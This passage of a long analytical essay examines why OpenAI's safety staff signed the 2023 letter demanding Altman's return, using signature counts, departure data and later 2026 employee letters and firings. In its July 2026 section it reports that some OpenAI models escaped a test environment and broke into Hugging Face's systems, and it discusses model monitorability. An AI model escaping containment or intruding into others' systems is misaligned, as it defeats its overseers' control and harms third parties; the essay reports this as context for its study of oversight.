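| 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 4.5 | 10 |
| 0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 4.6 | 1 |

The two groups of ten differ by only one person, and in each group only one person was willing to sign alone. But an outsider who saw only the totals would think that one group strongly supported the petition and the other strongly opposed it.

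OpenAI's letter was probably less fragile than this. If dozens of employees had already announced they were quitting, dozens had thresholds at or near zero, and one cautious person could not have stopped the letter from spreading. Everyone had also seen from the hearts and slogans that many colleagues supported Altman. About two-thirds of the company had signed by the time the press first counted the signatures, so there is no public record of the early stage when the letter might have stalled.

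An employee who fully supported Altman could also have had a high threshold. A threat to resign is useless if only five people make it, so a supporter might sensibly have waited for a few hundred names. In Granovetter's model, that person would be indistinguishable from a frightened opponent who gave in at the same point.

### What 97% can and can't tell us

Some simple algebra shows how little the final count reveals about private opinion. Suppose that 99% of the employees who privately supported the letter signed it, with the rest on leave or out of reach. Let x be the share of the company that supported it, and d the share of everyone else who signed anyway. To reach a total of 97%:

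0.99x + d(1 − x) = 0.97

so

x = (0.97 − d) / (0.99 − d)

| Share of non-supporters who signed anyway (d) | Share who privately supported the letter (x) |
|---|---|
| 50% | 96% |
| 90% | 78% |
| 96% | 33% |

The same 97% could therefore come from a company that was almost united or from one where two-thirds of the staff had private objections. The last row is hard to believe, because it requires nearly everyone with objections to have signed, and some people on the safety teams did not. But the middle row is quite possible, and would mean that about 170 employees did not really support the letter and more than 150 of them signed it anyway.

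None of these figures is specific to safety researchers, who were a small part of the company, so most of them could have had private doubts without visibly changing the total.

Granovetter noted that people often give more weight to what their friends do than to what strangers do. A researcher on a team of 20 would probably have cared more about whether teammates had signed than about the signatures of several hundred engineers and salespeople. The Superalignment team's two leaders had acted differently. Sutskever's name was on the letter early, while Leike's was still missing from the 702-name copy. A team member who was unsure would therefore have been following one of the leaders whether they signed or not.

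The interpretability authors were slower to sign than the rest of OpenAI. Having a respected manager who hadn't signed may have made it easier for them to wait, even if they were no braver than their colleagues and thought no worse of Altman. This is speculation, and nine people are too few to test it.

### Whether anyone signed unwillingly

Nobody has shown that OpenAI or Altman threatened or punished employees to make them sign. Leike remained joint head of the Superalignment team until he resigned in May 2024. Aschenbrenner lost his job that spring and later said the company had first questioned him about his loyalty, but that was months after the letter.

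The lack of punishment is weak evidence that employees felt free not to sign. If Toner was right, they were afraid because of things they had seen before November 2023, and nobody needed to threaten them again. Almost everyone signed, so few people were left to punish. Employees could also have signed out of fear even if they were mistaken about the danger.

The lack of public regret is stronger evidence against widespread fear. After the exit agreements became public in May 2024 and Altman disowned their equity terms, former employees had less to fear from speaking. Several have since criticized him harshly, but no safety researcher seems to have said under their own name that they wanted the board to win and signed because they were scared. This would be embarrassing to admit, and those still working at OpenAI have obvious reasons not to. Even so, if dozens of safety staff had signed out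 of fear, it is a little surprising that none of those who left has said so.

Harsh criticism from former staff doesn't show that they were hiding their opinions in 2023. Fortune (2025) reported that Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher who had moved to Anthropic, called Altman "a person of low integrity" in a 2025 court declaration and said he had lied to employees about how much he knew of the exit agreements. The alleged lie concerned a scandal that broke six months after the letter, so Markov may have changed his mind.

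Others have stood by their support or explained it by reasons other than fear. Achiam defended Altman at length within days of the crisis. Campbell had perhaps the best opportunity to blame pressure, because she no longer worked for Altman and was testifying for the side suing him. It would have helped Musk's case if she had said that everyone was signing and she was afraid not to, but she talked about Microsoft instead.

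## How the explanations can be told apart

Safety researchers signed the letter for quite different reasons, which we can't tell from the signatures alone. To separate the motives, we have to ask what each would have led a signer to do in other circumstances, and then look at what the signers did after the crisis.

The table gives the predictions for a researcher with only one motive. Most people presumably had several.

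| Motive | Gone to Microsoft if the board refused? | Signed in a secret ballot? | Accepted an independent board without Altman? | After the share sale and the crisis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protecting the safety work | Only if most of the staff went | Yes | Yes, if most of the staff stayed | Stays while OpenAI supports the work |
| Distrust of the board | Not necessarily | Yes | Yes | Asks the new board for evidence |
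| Money | Only with a written offer matching the lost equity | Yes | Only if the sale went ahead at the same price | Stays while units vest, or sells and leaves |
| Loyalty to Altman | Yes | Yes | No | Stays and defends him |
| Loyalty to colleagues | If they went | Yes | If they did | Leaves if they leave |
| Pressure | Only if nearly everyone went | No | Goes along with the majority | Leaves or criticizes once it feels safe |

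### Three choices nobody had to make

The board gave in, so nobody had to go to Microsoft. Courthouse News reported that Nadella testified he wanted to keep Altman and Brockman from joining Google or Musk's xAI, so he evidently thought they had other options. One unnamed source told Business Insider that the staff's threat to leave for Microsoft was a sort of bluff, but another said they would have gone and then probably left for startups such as Anthropic at the first opportunity.

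Safety researchers who left OpenAI the following year tended to choose smaller companies. Leike joined Anthropic, as did Steven Bills and the OpenAI co-founder John Schulman, who had both signed the letter, according to Sherwood News' *OpenAI’s leadership is in upheaval, but overall turnover looks shockingly low* (2024). So did Todor Markov, another signer. Sutskever founded his own company, Safe Superintelligence. None of the five went to Microsoft, which suggests that individual researchers had better options than Campbell's fear of Microsoft implies. But Campbell was worried about where OpenAI's staff as a whole would go, and Anthropic could hardly have taken in hundreds of people overnight.

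Nobody polled the staff in private either. The closest substitute is an open letter that thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published on 4 June 2024, asking for a "right to warn". They wanted companies to stop using exit agreements to silence criticism, set up anonymous ways to raise concerns about risk, and not retaliate against people who went public after those had failed. Mowshowitz reproduces the letter with its signers. Eleven of the thirteen were current or former OpenAI employees, and all four current ones signed anonymously. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee of any company to give his name, and he said he had nothing in particular to warn about.

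So at least four people at OpenAI held an opinion about AI companies that they would not express under their own names, as the pressure explanation predicts. But they had reasons for caution in June 2024 that they did not have in November 2023. OpenAI had fired Aschenbrenner in April, and the terms of the exit agreements had become public in May. Four people is also a small number, and they may not have worked on safety.

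Nobody offered the staff an independent board without Altman, but their response to the settlement is some evidence of how they would have reacted to one. The signers had threatened to leave unless all the directors resigned, yet D'Angelo stayed and, by Altman's account, OpenAI did not lose a single employee. So the signers were willing to accept a director they had called incompetent, at least once Altman was back. We don't know whether they would have given up Altman to remove all four directors, but the dozens who reportedly said they were quitting on Sunday night, after hearing that he would not return, probably would not have.

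The new board released no written report of its review. Anyone who had signed mainly because the old directors gave no written evidence should have objected to this too, but no second staff letter appeared. The signers may have trusted the new directors to have read the evidence properly, or may simply have been tired of the subject. Still, the lack of written evidence does not seem to have been most signers' main concern.

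### Who left in 2024 and why

The share sale closed in February 2024, and safety researchers began leaving the same month. *OpenAI: Exodus* (Mowshowitz, 2024) lists the dates of their departures and the reasons known by that May. Saunders resigned from the Superalignment team on 15 February. He described some of his work in his announcement, and answered "no comment" when someone asked why he had quit.

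On 11 April OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner and another safety researcher, Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking confidential information. Aschenbrenner told Patel that the alleged leak was a brainstorming document about preparing for AGI, which he had shared with three outside researchers for feedback after removing a sensitive reference. He said this was normal at OpenAI at the time. When he pressed the company to say what was confidential, it pointed to a line about planning for AGI by 2027 or 2028.

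He also said that shortly before he lost his job, a lawyer asked him about his views on AGI and security, whether he and the Superalignment team were "loyal to the company", and what he had been doing during the board crisis. If this is accurate, someone at OpenAI still thought it worth asking which side a safety researcher had been on, almost five months after the crisis. Employees who had feared that refusing to sign might count against them would have felt they were right.

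But Aschenbrenner did not say that OpenAI fired him over the letter. He said the company told him it was firing him instead of warning him because he had already received a warning, for sending board members a memo on what he considered OpenAI's very poor security. He had also been promoted a few months before he was fired, and companies don't usually promote people they are trying to sideline. All of this comes from Aschenbrenner, and OpenAI did not respond when Transformer asked for comment.

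Izmailov's firing is hard to reconcile with the idea that OpenAI was punishing non-signers. His name was among the first 505 on the letter, and OpenAI fired him on the same day and on the same grounds as Aschenbrenner.

Kokotajlo also resigned in April, after losing confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly as it approached AGI. He wrote in June that he had joined hoping the company would invest much more in safety research as its models improved, but that it "never made this pivot". He had urged Altman to make that change in 2023. According to a New York Times report that Mowshowitz quotes, he said that Altman claimed to agree but that little changed. In *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024), Kokotajlo says he had started to consider leaving before the board crisis and "should have just done it".

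Sutskever announced his departure on 14 May, and Leike resigned within hours. Sutskever said he was leaving for a new project that was personally meaningful to him, and cited no complaint. Leike explained his resignation on 17 May, writing that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about its priorities "for quite some time" and that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). In the same thread, he said that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for the past few months and had sometimes struggled to get computing power. OpenAI dissolved the Superalignment team that week and moved its work into other research groups.

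Campbell stayed until later in 2024, when OpenAI disbanded her team, AGI Readiness. Business Insider reported her testimony that about half the team left the company when they could have taken other jobs there. According to TechCrunch, she said OpenAI had been very focused on research when she joined in 2021. She had signed to keep OpenAI in one piece, and her staying for roughly a year and leaving when her team closed is about what the safety explanation predicts.

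### Whether non-signers left faster

In June 2024, Mowshowitz wrote about letters like this one that if "a huge portion of those who do not sign are gone six months later", there were two main explanations. The non-signers might have chosen to leave because they felt unwelcome or thought their own work was harmful. Or OpenAI might have frozen them out, in which case many signers probably signed to protect themselves.

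The fullest count comes from Manifold's *How many OpenAI employees who were not among the first 505*, a question on a prediction market site. Its creator compared the leaked copies of the letter with known departures up to late September 2024:

| Position on the letter | Employees | Known departures | Share who left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Among the first 505 names | 505 | 24 | 4.8% |
| Added by the 702-name copy | 197 | 13 | 6.6% |
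| Missing from the 702-name copy | 68 | 19 | 27.9% |

These are minimum figures, because some people leave without announcing it. Sherwood News had a data company check all 702 names against public employment records and found that 41 people, or about 6%, had left by September, which is close to the 37 in the table.

Employees missing from the copy were about five times as likely to leave as those on it. But of the 68 missing, only 23 to 25 never signed, and the rest signed late. If all 19 who left were non-signers, about 80% of the non-signers had left. If late signers and non-signers were equally likely to leave, the figure was closer to 28%. When Mowshowitz made his observation, the Manifold user had confirmed only about seven departures among the 68. Seven would be most of the eight or so non-signers that Patel suggested, but only 29% of 24.

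The Manifold user thought a person's prospects at OpenAI were strongly correlated with how quickly they had signed, but admitted having been too pessimistic about how many people would leave. The correlation is real, but it may reflect who worked on safety. Eleven of the 19 leavers worked on safety or closely related policy. Safety researchers were slower to sign, and many left whether they had signed or not. That would make people whose names were missing appear to have fared worse even if OpenAI never held the letter against anyone.

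We can check this by looking only at safety researchers. Mowshowitz listed seven who had left by mid-May, and Goldman named another eight by late August. Of these fifteen, eight were missing from the 702-name copy: Leike, Aschenbrenner, Saunders, Kokotajlo, Jeff Wu, Collin Burns, Jonathan Uesato and Yuri Burda. The other seven had signed: Sutskever, Schulman, Bills, Markov, Izmailov, Ryan Lowe and Jan Hendrik Kirchner. Including Carroll Wainwright, who had also left by June and was missing from the copy, would raise the number missing to nine.

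Turning this into a rate requires knowing how many safety researchers there were on each side to begin with. Kokotajlo told Goldman that about 30 people had worked on AGI safety and about 16 remained, which fits a list of fifteen leavers fairly well. At least nine of the 30 must have been missing from the copy, because Leo Gao was missing too and is not on either list of leavers. Beyond that we have to guess:

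| Missing from the copy, out of 30 | Share of the missing who left | Share of the signers who left |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 89% | 33% |
| 13 | 62% | 41% |
| 16 | 50% | 50% |

The middle row is perhaps the most reasonable guess, because four of the nine interpretability authors were missing from the letter, and the same proportion of 30 is about 13. In that case, non-signers did leave more often than signers. But if 15 of the 30 had left at random, there would still have been about a 23% chance that at least 8 of them were non-signers. The evidence is too weak to show that OpenAI pushed out safety researchers for not signing.

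Somewhere between a third and a half of the safety researchers who signed had left OpenAI by the end of August, compared with about 6% of everyone on the 702-name copy of the letter. They worked for the same chief executive and held the same kind of equity as the other signers, so if they had signed only for money or out of loyalty to Altman, they should have stayed about as often as everyone else. Their leaving fits the safety explanation better, though they may also have had unusually good offers from Anthropic.

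Their departures could also mean that they signed under pressure and left when they felt able to. The timing is weak evidence against this. Goldman reports that Schulman, Bills, Markov and Kirchner left after Sutskever and Leike, the Superalignment team's two leaders. If they had only been waiting for the crisis to pass and the share sale to pay out, they could have left in February or March.

Turnover among the other signers can't really test the money explanation, because that explanation fits both staying and leaving. Their low turnover could mean that they were happy, or that they were waiting for more units to vest and for the next sale. The technology writer Siegler suggested that share sales might instead have made OpenAI's early staff rich enough to leave.

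### Acting against their own interest

Refusing money is better evidence. When Kokotajlo resigned, he refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement, although he expected to lose his vested equity. The equity was worth roughly $2 million and made up 85% of his family's net worth. If both figures are right, refusing would have left the family with about $350,000. He wrote that he and his wife "thought hard about it", and he told OpenAI he could not sign because he did not think the policy was ethical. OpenAI later backed down under public criticism and he kept the equity, but he could not have counted on that when he refused in April.

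Aschenbrenner turned down close to a million dollars in equity, later telling Patel that "freedom is priceless." OpenAI had fired him just before his first units were due to vest, and it offered him the equity if he signed an exit agreement.

These refusals show that some safety researchers would risk a great deal of money for the right to speak. But neither Kokotajlo nor Aschenbrenner was on the 702-name copy of the letter, so we can't infer from their refusals what the signers would have done. Someone who refuses to sign one document under pressure may also be more likely to refuse another.

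A court brief from April 2025 is more useful here because some of the people behind it had also signed the 2023 letter. *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk's lawsuit* (Goldman, 2025) names the twelve people who supported Musk's case that OpenAI was abandoning its nonprofit mission. Three of them had signed the letter: Campbell, Markov and Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy. Five were missing from the 702-name copy: Kokotajlo, Saunders, Wainwright, Wu and Girish Sastry, another policy researcher. Jacob Hilton had left OpenAI before the crisis, and it is unclear whether Steven Adler, Richard Ngo and Neil Chowdhury signed.

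Seventeen months after the crisis, signers and apparent non-signers were making the same argument to the same judge. The signers on the brief evidently cared about the nonprofit's mission by then, even though they had demanded the resignation of the board that was supposed to protect it. That is easier to explain if they had signed to save OpenAI, or because they objected to those particular directors, than if they had signed purely out of devotion to Altman.

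Markov, who was among the first 505 people to sign in 2023, later took a public position against his own financial interest. He told Goldman that he would "lose a lot of money" if Musk won, because a large fraction of his savings was in OpenAI equity. But speaking out probably put less of his money at risk than it appears to, because one name among twelve on a brief was unlikely to decide the lawsuit. Kokotajlo and Aschenbrenner, by contrast, each faced a loss that depended entirely on their own decision. Markov was also working for Anthropic, one of OpenAI's competitors, by the time he spoke out.

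The right-to-warn letter is weaker evidence about why people signed the November 2023 letter. Only three of its named signers (Kokotajlo, Saunders and Wainwright) are known to have been at OpenAI during the crisis, and none of them appears on the 702-name copy of the November letter. If any November signers also signed the right-to-warn letter, they did so anonymously.

Achiam, who had defended Altman in November 2023, opposed the right-to-warn letter. He told its signers that they were making "a serious error" because their proposal would let safety staff decide for themselves when to disclose confidential information. He argued that the leaders of AI companies had long let their staff discuss the dangers of AI in public, and that leaks would destroy the trust that made this possible. He still sided with the leadership seven months after the crisis, which suggests that he had meant what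 he wrote during it.

### Why a resignation in 2024 is weak evidence about 2023

A researcher could have signed the letter gladly in November 2023 and still had good reason to leave by the following summer, because a lot happened in between. Aschenbrenner said that after the crisis OpenAI changed its priorities and decided not to keep its promise of computing power for the Superalignment team. The scandal over the exit agreements did not break until May 2024.

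People with inside knowledge also described a slow loss of faith. One told Vox it was "a process of trust collapsing bit by bit" (quoted by Mowshowitz). Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* (2024) likened events at OpenAI to a pattern at Meta and Google, in which executives back a safety or ethics team for a while, lose interest as commercial pressure grows, and break it up after its members complain. If that happened at OpenAI, many of the same people might have left even if the board had never fired Altman.

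Some made-up numbers show how little a departure reveals. Suppose that one in five of the safety researchers who signed did so against their private wishes, and that 60% of these reluctant signers left in 2024, compared with 30% of the willing ones. The share of leavers who had signed reluctantly would be:

(0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.3) = 0.12 / 0.36 ≈ 33%

Two-thirds of the people who left would have signed willingly, even though reluctant signers were twice as likely to go.

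The reasons people give when they leave can also be misleading. Sutskever wrote the memo against Altman and later defended the firing under oath. Yet in his May 2024 farewell post, he wrote that he was confident OpenAI would build AGI that was "both safe and beneficial" under Altman, Brockman and Murati. Anyone who read only that post would have thought he was a loyal supporter of Altman. He may have been sincere, or just polite, or wary of the exit agreement.

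## What the letter showed about the allegiance of safety staff

The directors who fired Altman got almost no public support from the employees whose work they were there to protect. This matters beyond OpenAI because anyone who oversees an AI company from outside depends on its safety staff to report problems and cooperate when the overseer acts.

Some people conclude that safety staff are loyal to their employer when it matters most. Others think the staff were loyal to OpenAI's mission but could not act on that loyalty because the board stayed silent. Another possible reading puts more weight on the staff's power than on their motives, because employees overruled a board and could do so in future for the sake of safety. Events in 2026 tested some of these views.

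### Loyal to the company when it counts

The nonprofit board existed to act when the company's interests conflicted with humanity's. When the two align, safety staff can serve both, so their allegiance hardly matters. November 2023 was the first time the directors had used their power in a way that put the business at risk, and many safety researchers sided with the business. If they will support oversight only when it requires little sacrifice, nobody can rely on them as a check.

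On an internet forum that week, one person argued that the board's whole purpose was to stop employees' financial interests from controlling the company, and that by signing, nearly all the employees had in effect opposed the Charter. This person concluded that Altman had won long before the directors moved against him, by hiring people who didn't believe in the Charter. (Altman has said that he approved every hire himself.) Another person was struck that employees treated Toner's remark about the company's destruction as proof that she was a fanatic, even though it was close to the Charter's own position.

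This goes too far, since the signers accused the directors of undermining the mission, and the Charter can support either side. But the point about hiring could hold even if nobody rejected the Charter. A company that offers high principles and very high pay will attract many people who come mainly for the pay, and they may eventually outnumber the rest.

The signers sided with their managers and colleagues against the board, which was legally in charge of OpenAI, so "employer" is also not quite the right word for what they were loyal to. Loyalty to managers and colleagues is arguably worse for an overseer, because a board can't win it by having the right legal powers.

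Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, has argued for distrusting the position of safety staff without questioning their sincerity. Bengio (2026) addressed *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* to researchers he had trained and others who had learned from his work. He argued that safety work inside the companies was not slowing a dangerous race enough, partly because it sometimes conflicted with the main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He admitted that he had played down the dangers for years so that he could keep doing work he loved. He also quoted Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic the month before and described "this atmosphere of almost resignation" among colleagues who kept their heads down and made their own work as safe as they could.

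Benton (2026) writes in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* that many safety researchers at AI companies want to do what is right but feel trapped, because less careful people may take their company's place if it stops, and they may be taking part in enormous harm if it continues. Campbell's reason for signing in 2023 was much the same, with Microsoft as the less careful company. Someone who reasons this way will nearly always conclude that staying with their own company is the responsible choice, because there is nearly always a worse company.

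Bengio wasn't writing about the 2023 letter, and he had jobs to fill at LawZero, the nonprofit he founded to build safer AI. He also conceded that insiders have far more information and resources than the public, which is a serious problem for his advice. If everyone who puts safety first leaves, the remaining staff will be those most loyal to the company, and outside overseers will have no one inside it to contact.

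### Loyal to a mission, with nothing to go on

Suppose a safety researcher at OpenAI cared only about the mission. On Monday 20 November 2023, the directors and the executives both said they were defending that mission. The executives gave a detailed account of what would happen next, while the directors had offered two short statements and no examples. The researcher could have backed the directors only by assuming that they were right because they were directors. It isn't obvious that we should want such obedience from safety staff, since a board can be wrong or fall under the influence of the people it oversees.

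The silence would have bothered people in more ordinary workplaces too. OpenAI's directors told staff less about removing the chief executive than one finance firm told a team about a layoff. Someone in the same forum discussion who worked at the firm recalled that it laid off two people from a team of about seven. The manager and the manager's boss met the rest of the team that day to explain what had happened and who would take over the work.

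This defense is weak because benefiting humanity is such a broad aim that a researcher could have signed, refused to sign, resigned or stayed, and called any of those choices loyal to "the mission." The claim is meaningful only if it implies that safety staff will act against the company when they have the facts. Several did in 2024, when they resigned over OpenAI's priorities. But having the facts was not enough for everyone, since Sutskever and Murati knew the case against Altman in November 2023 and still signed the letter.

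### Strong enough to overrule a board

OpenAI's directors had complete legal authority to fire Altman, but the employees reversed the decision in four days. They had that power because OpenAI was worth very little without them, not because any law or contract gave it to them. In principle, the same 700 people could use the same power to refuse to release a model until somebody had tested it properly.

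Tech workers had already won something similar at Google. In 2018, employees objected to Project Maven, in which the company was helping the US military analyze aerial surveillance images with AI. Their objections contributed to Google's decision not to renew the work, as Nolan (2026) recounts in *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight*. But Amazon and Microsoft then took over the work, and safety researchers often care more about whether something is done at all than about which company does it.

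The 2023 letter also makes staff power look greater than it is, because the signers wanted the same thing as the executives, the investors and Microsoft. To find out what employees can do for safety, we need a case where they asked for something that management did not already want.

### The February 2026 letter on military use

The closest thing to such a case began with a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, a rival company, over the use of Anthropic's AI model, Claude. Anthropic wanted to rule out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon insisted on "all lawful use". On Thursday 26 February, employees of Google and OpenAI published an open letter titled "We Will Not Be Divided". They urged their leaders to "put aside their differences and stand together" and keep refusing to allow those two uses, according to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees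 sign open letter in 'solidarity' with Anthropic*. At that point the letter had more than 450 signatures, almost 400 of them from Google, and roughly half the signers had given their names.

Hvylya, citing The Atlantic, reported that nearly 100 OpenAI employees eventually signed the letter. The letter appeared before OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal, not just after it as Hvylya reported, so the signers were asking OpenAI not to give way rather than protesting that it had.

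Altman seemed to agree with them. In a memo to staff that Thursday evening, he wrote that AI should not be used for mass surveillance or autonomous lethal weapons, and called these "our main red lines", according to Axios' *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight* (2026). He also wrote that he still hoped to reach a deal with the Pentagon. He reached one on Friday, hours after Anthropic's talks collapsed.

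OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) includes the main terms. The Pentagon may use OpenAI's system "for all lawful purposes", but the system may not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. OpenAI argues that this is stronger than it looks, because the contract refers to the laws and policies as they stood when it was signed, the models run only in the cloud, and OpenAI keeps control of its own safeguards. Anthropic had already dismissed the cloud restriction as inadequate because modern military systems, it said, blur the line between the cloud and the weapon. Transformer's *OpenAI's Pentagon red lines are a mirage* called OpenAI's claim to have prevented mass surveillance "misleading at best".

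Three days later, OpenAI changed the contract. The new wording bars deliberate surveillance of Americans, including through personal data bought from companies, and intelligence agencies such as the NSA would need a separate agreement. Nolan (2026) reports in *Sam Altman says OpenAI is renegotiating with the Pentagon* that Altman told staff the original deal had "looked opportunistic and sloppy". Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at an AI law think tank, called the new terms a significant improvement on surveillance but noted that they did not address autonomous weapons.

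The signers got roughly half of what they wanted, and they can't claim all the credit, because customers were angry too. The Next Web (2026) reported that uninstalls of ChatGPT rose 295% after the announcement. At an all-hands meeting the day after the amendment, Altman spoke to employees about how the military used their work. He told them they might approve of one strike and disapprove of another, but "You don't get to weigh in on that", according to The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says company doesn't 'get to make operational decisions'*.

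At least one person, OpenAI's head of hardware and robotics Caitlin Kalinowski, resigned over the deal. More than 30 employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, acting in a personal capacity, also filed a court brief supporting Anthropic against the government. Their support for a competitor appears to be good evidence that staff aren't simply loyal to their employer, but it took less courage than it might seem because OpenAI had itself publicly said the government was wrong to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

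### A petition that management endorsed

Many more OpenAI employees signed the petition *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) that July. A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that some of its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The petition warned that companies might soon automate AI research, and that progress could then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results. Its only request was for the US government to back work with other countries on the technology and rules needed to "deliberately pace" the automation of AI research.

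*1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) explains that the petition's signers wanted the option to slow down later if needed, and were not calling for a slowdown now. OpenAI and Anthropic officially endorsed the petition. Altman said in a podcast interview the same day that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" (ABC7 Los Angeles, *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, 2026).

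The petition reached 1,171 signatures across the industry, 394 of them from OpenAI. Pachocki, who had resigned in protest on the day of Altman's firing in 2023, signed as OpenAI's chief scientist. Leo Gao, who was still at the company and whose name had been missing from the 702-name copy of the 2023 letter, also signed. Gao wrote that the world was "locked in a deadly race" and that nobody was willing to stop alone. He and Pachocki had apparently responded very differently to the 2023 crisis, but both could sign the petition because signing did not require them to choose between OpenAI and anything else.

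The petition's effect is harder to judge. Altman and Amodei both later warned the UN Security Council about AI, in speeches Bengio called very similar to his own. But Bengio also wrote that the companies had kept pushing relentlessly toward AI that improves itself. Benton thought the tools for pacing could be built but the political will was missing. He thought companies also lacked legal protection, because agreeing to restrain themselves could break antitrust law.

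OpenAI had roughly 4,500 employees in 2026, so 394 signatures is about 9% of the staff, compared with 97% for the 2023 letter. The share may have been lower, because OpenAI reportedly planned to grow to about 8,000 people by the end of the year. If it had 6,000 by July, the share was under 7%.

| | November 2023 | February 2026 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addressed to | OpenAI's board | Leaders of Google and OpenAI | US government |
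| Request | Resign and reinstate Altman | Keep refusing two military uses | Support tools for pacing AI |
| OpenAI signers | About 747 | Nearly 100 | 394 |
| Share of OpenAI staff | 97% | About 2% | About 9% |
| Threat to leave | Yes | No | No |
| OpenAI's executives | Signed first | Shared the aims, then made a deal | Endorsed it |
| Outcome | Altman returned | Contract amended on surveillance | Statements of support |

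The percentages of OpenAI employees who signed in 2023 and 2026 don't show that they care ten times as much about Altman as about safety. In 2023 the signers made a demand that the board could meet within a day, about something that affected everyone's job and savings. In 2026 the signers asked a government to support research. An employee could fully agree with that request and not bother to sign, because nothing was going to happen to them either way.

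The risks of signing or not signing also differed. Once nearly everyone had signed the 2023 letter, a missing name stood out and might have annoyed a returning chief executive. Nobody had reason to fear being among the 91% who didn't sign the pacing petition. Signing it wasn't dangerous either, because the chief scientist's name was near the top and the company supported it. The February letter drew the fewest names and was probably the riskiest to sign, because signers were telling their own leaders to turn down a customer.

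Leadership and company size also affect the comparison. Top executives headed the 2023 letter, at a company of 770 people in crisis. By 2026 OpenAI was about six times as large, and many of its employees had jobs far removed from research. If the petition went mainly to, say, 1,500 researchers and engineers, the 394 signers would be 26% of that group.

The most important difference may be that neither of the 2026 letters included a threat to resign. Employees had power in 2023 because the directors believed they would leave. Without that threat, the 2026 letters didn't really test whether staff could force OpenAI to be safer. They do suggest that employees are much less ready to use that power when executives aren't leading them.

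### The three dismissals of October 2026

On 1 October 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, an independent nonprofit that OpenAI had brought in to examine the incident. Wang helped run the program that sets out the evidence that OpenAI's systems are safe, and had coined the term "pacing", which the July petition popularized.

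OpenAI says the firings had nothing to do with the researchers' views. It said an investigation had found that they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It called this a breach of trust and said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026) reports that OpenAI also told Fortune it had found a pattern of misconduct with a number of violations, and that the company did not link the firings to METR or the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI has not published the details.

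The three replied on 8 October in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, wrote that the way the company had handled their dismissals had made former colleagues "afraid to speak". They denied being the source of a leak to The Information about a new and less monitorable kind of model. (A model is monitorable if people can follow its reasoning well enough to notice when it is about to do something wrong.) They also gave their own account of each case:

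- Korbak said he was told, in a meeting and not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote.
- Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep models monitorable. He said that board members and senior executives knew about this, and that he removed sensitive details before sharing anything.
- Wang had been given access to an executive's email for recruiting and had asked for its removal, which the IT department failed to carry out. She opened a sensitive message by accident, and said she reported it within minutes.

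Both sides have reasons to tell the story their way, but their public accounts don't seem to differ much on what happened. Korbak and Balesni did talk to outsiders, and Wang did open the email. The dispute is mostly about whether this broke the rules. OpenAI says its policies were clear, while the three say the company was developing policies for the investigation as it went along. OpenAI could largely settle that by publishing the policies and the dates they took effect, which should not require revealing anything secret.

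Aschenbrenner's account of his firing in 2024 was much the same. He had shared a document with outside researchers after removing something sensitive, and believed this was normal. Two similar disputes don't prove that OpenAI uses confidentiality rules against safety staff. They also have more reason than most employees to talk to outsiders, so they will break such rules more often even if the company applies them fairly. Either way, safety researchers who cooperate with outside overseers take a risk that most of their colleagues don't.

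The letter ends with "OpenAI is nothing without its people", the slogan that employees had posted in support of Altman in November 2023. The three researchers were now using it against his company's management. Wang also urged employees to "take a stand now", but nothing like the 2023 revolt seems to have followed. OpenAI had given about as much public detail about the three researchers' firing as the old board gave about Altman's. Firing a chief executive causes more alarm than firing three researchers, but a lack of explanation clearly isn't enough on its own to make OpenAI's staff revolt.

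### Two things that would settle it

A good explanation from the directors for firing Altman should have won over many of the safety staff if they were loyal to the mission, but not if they were loyal to the company. The old board didn't give one in time, so we can't know which they were loyal to. Korbak's case is suggestive because METR does explain itself, as it did in the detailed report it published in August on the Hugging Face incident. By his account, he worked closely with METR and lost his job over how he did so. But that is one disputed case, and METR could only investigate OpenAI, with no power to fire anyone. Helping an auditor is a much smaller thing than backing a board that might bring the company down.

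Winning over the safety staff might not have been enough. OpenAI's 30 or so safety researchers were 4% of its employees in late 2023, and the directors could not have kept the company going with them alone. An overseer needs safety researchers mainly because other employees may listen to them. The July petition is mildly encouraging because 394 people is almost certainly more than OpenAI's safety teams could have supplied.

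It also matters whether staff can disagree without losing their jobs or equity. In a June 2024 letter, current and former employees of AI companies argued that, without effective government oversight, they were "among the few people who can hold" the companies "accountable to the public". They added that confidentiality agreements kept them from raising concerns with anyone except the companies, as The Financial Gazette's *OpenAI employees want protections to speak out on 'serious risks' of AI* reported. OpenAI has dropped its threat to cancel critics' vested equity, but employees who lose their jobs there still normally lose their unvested equity.

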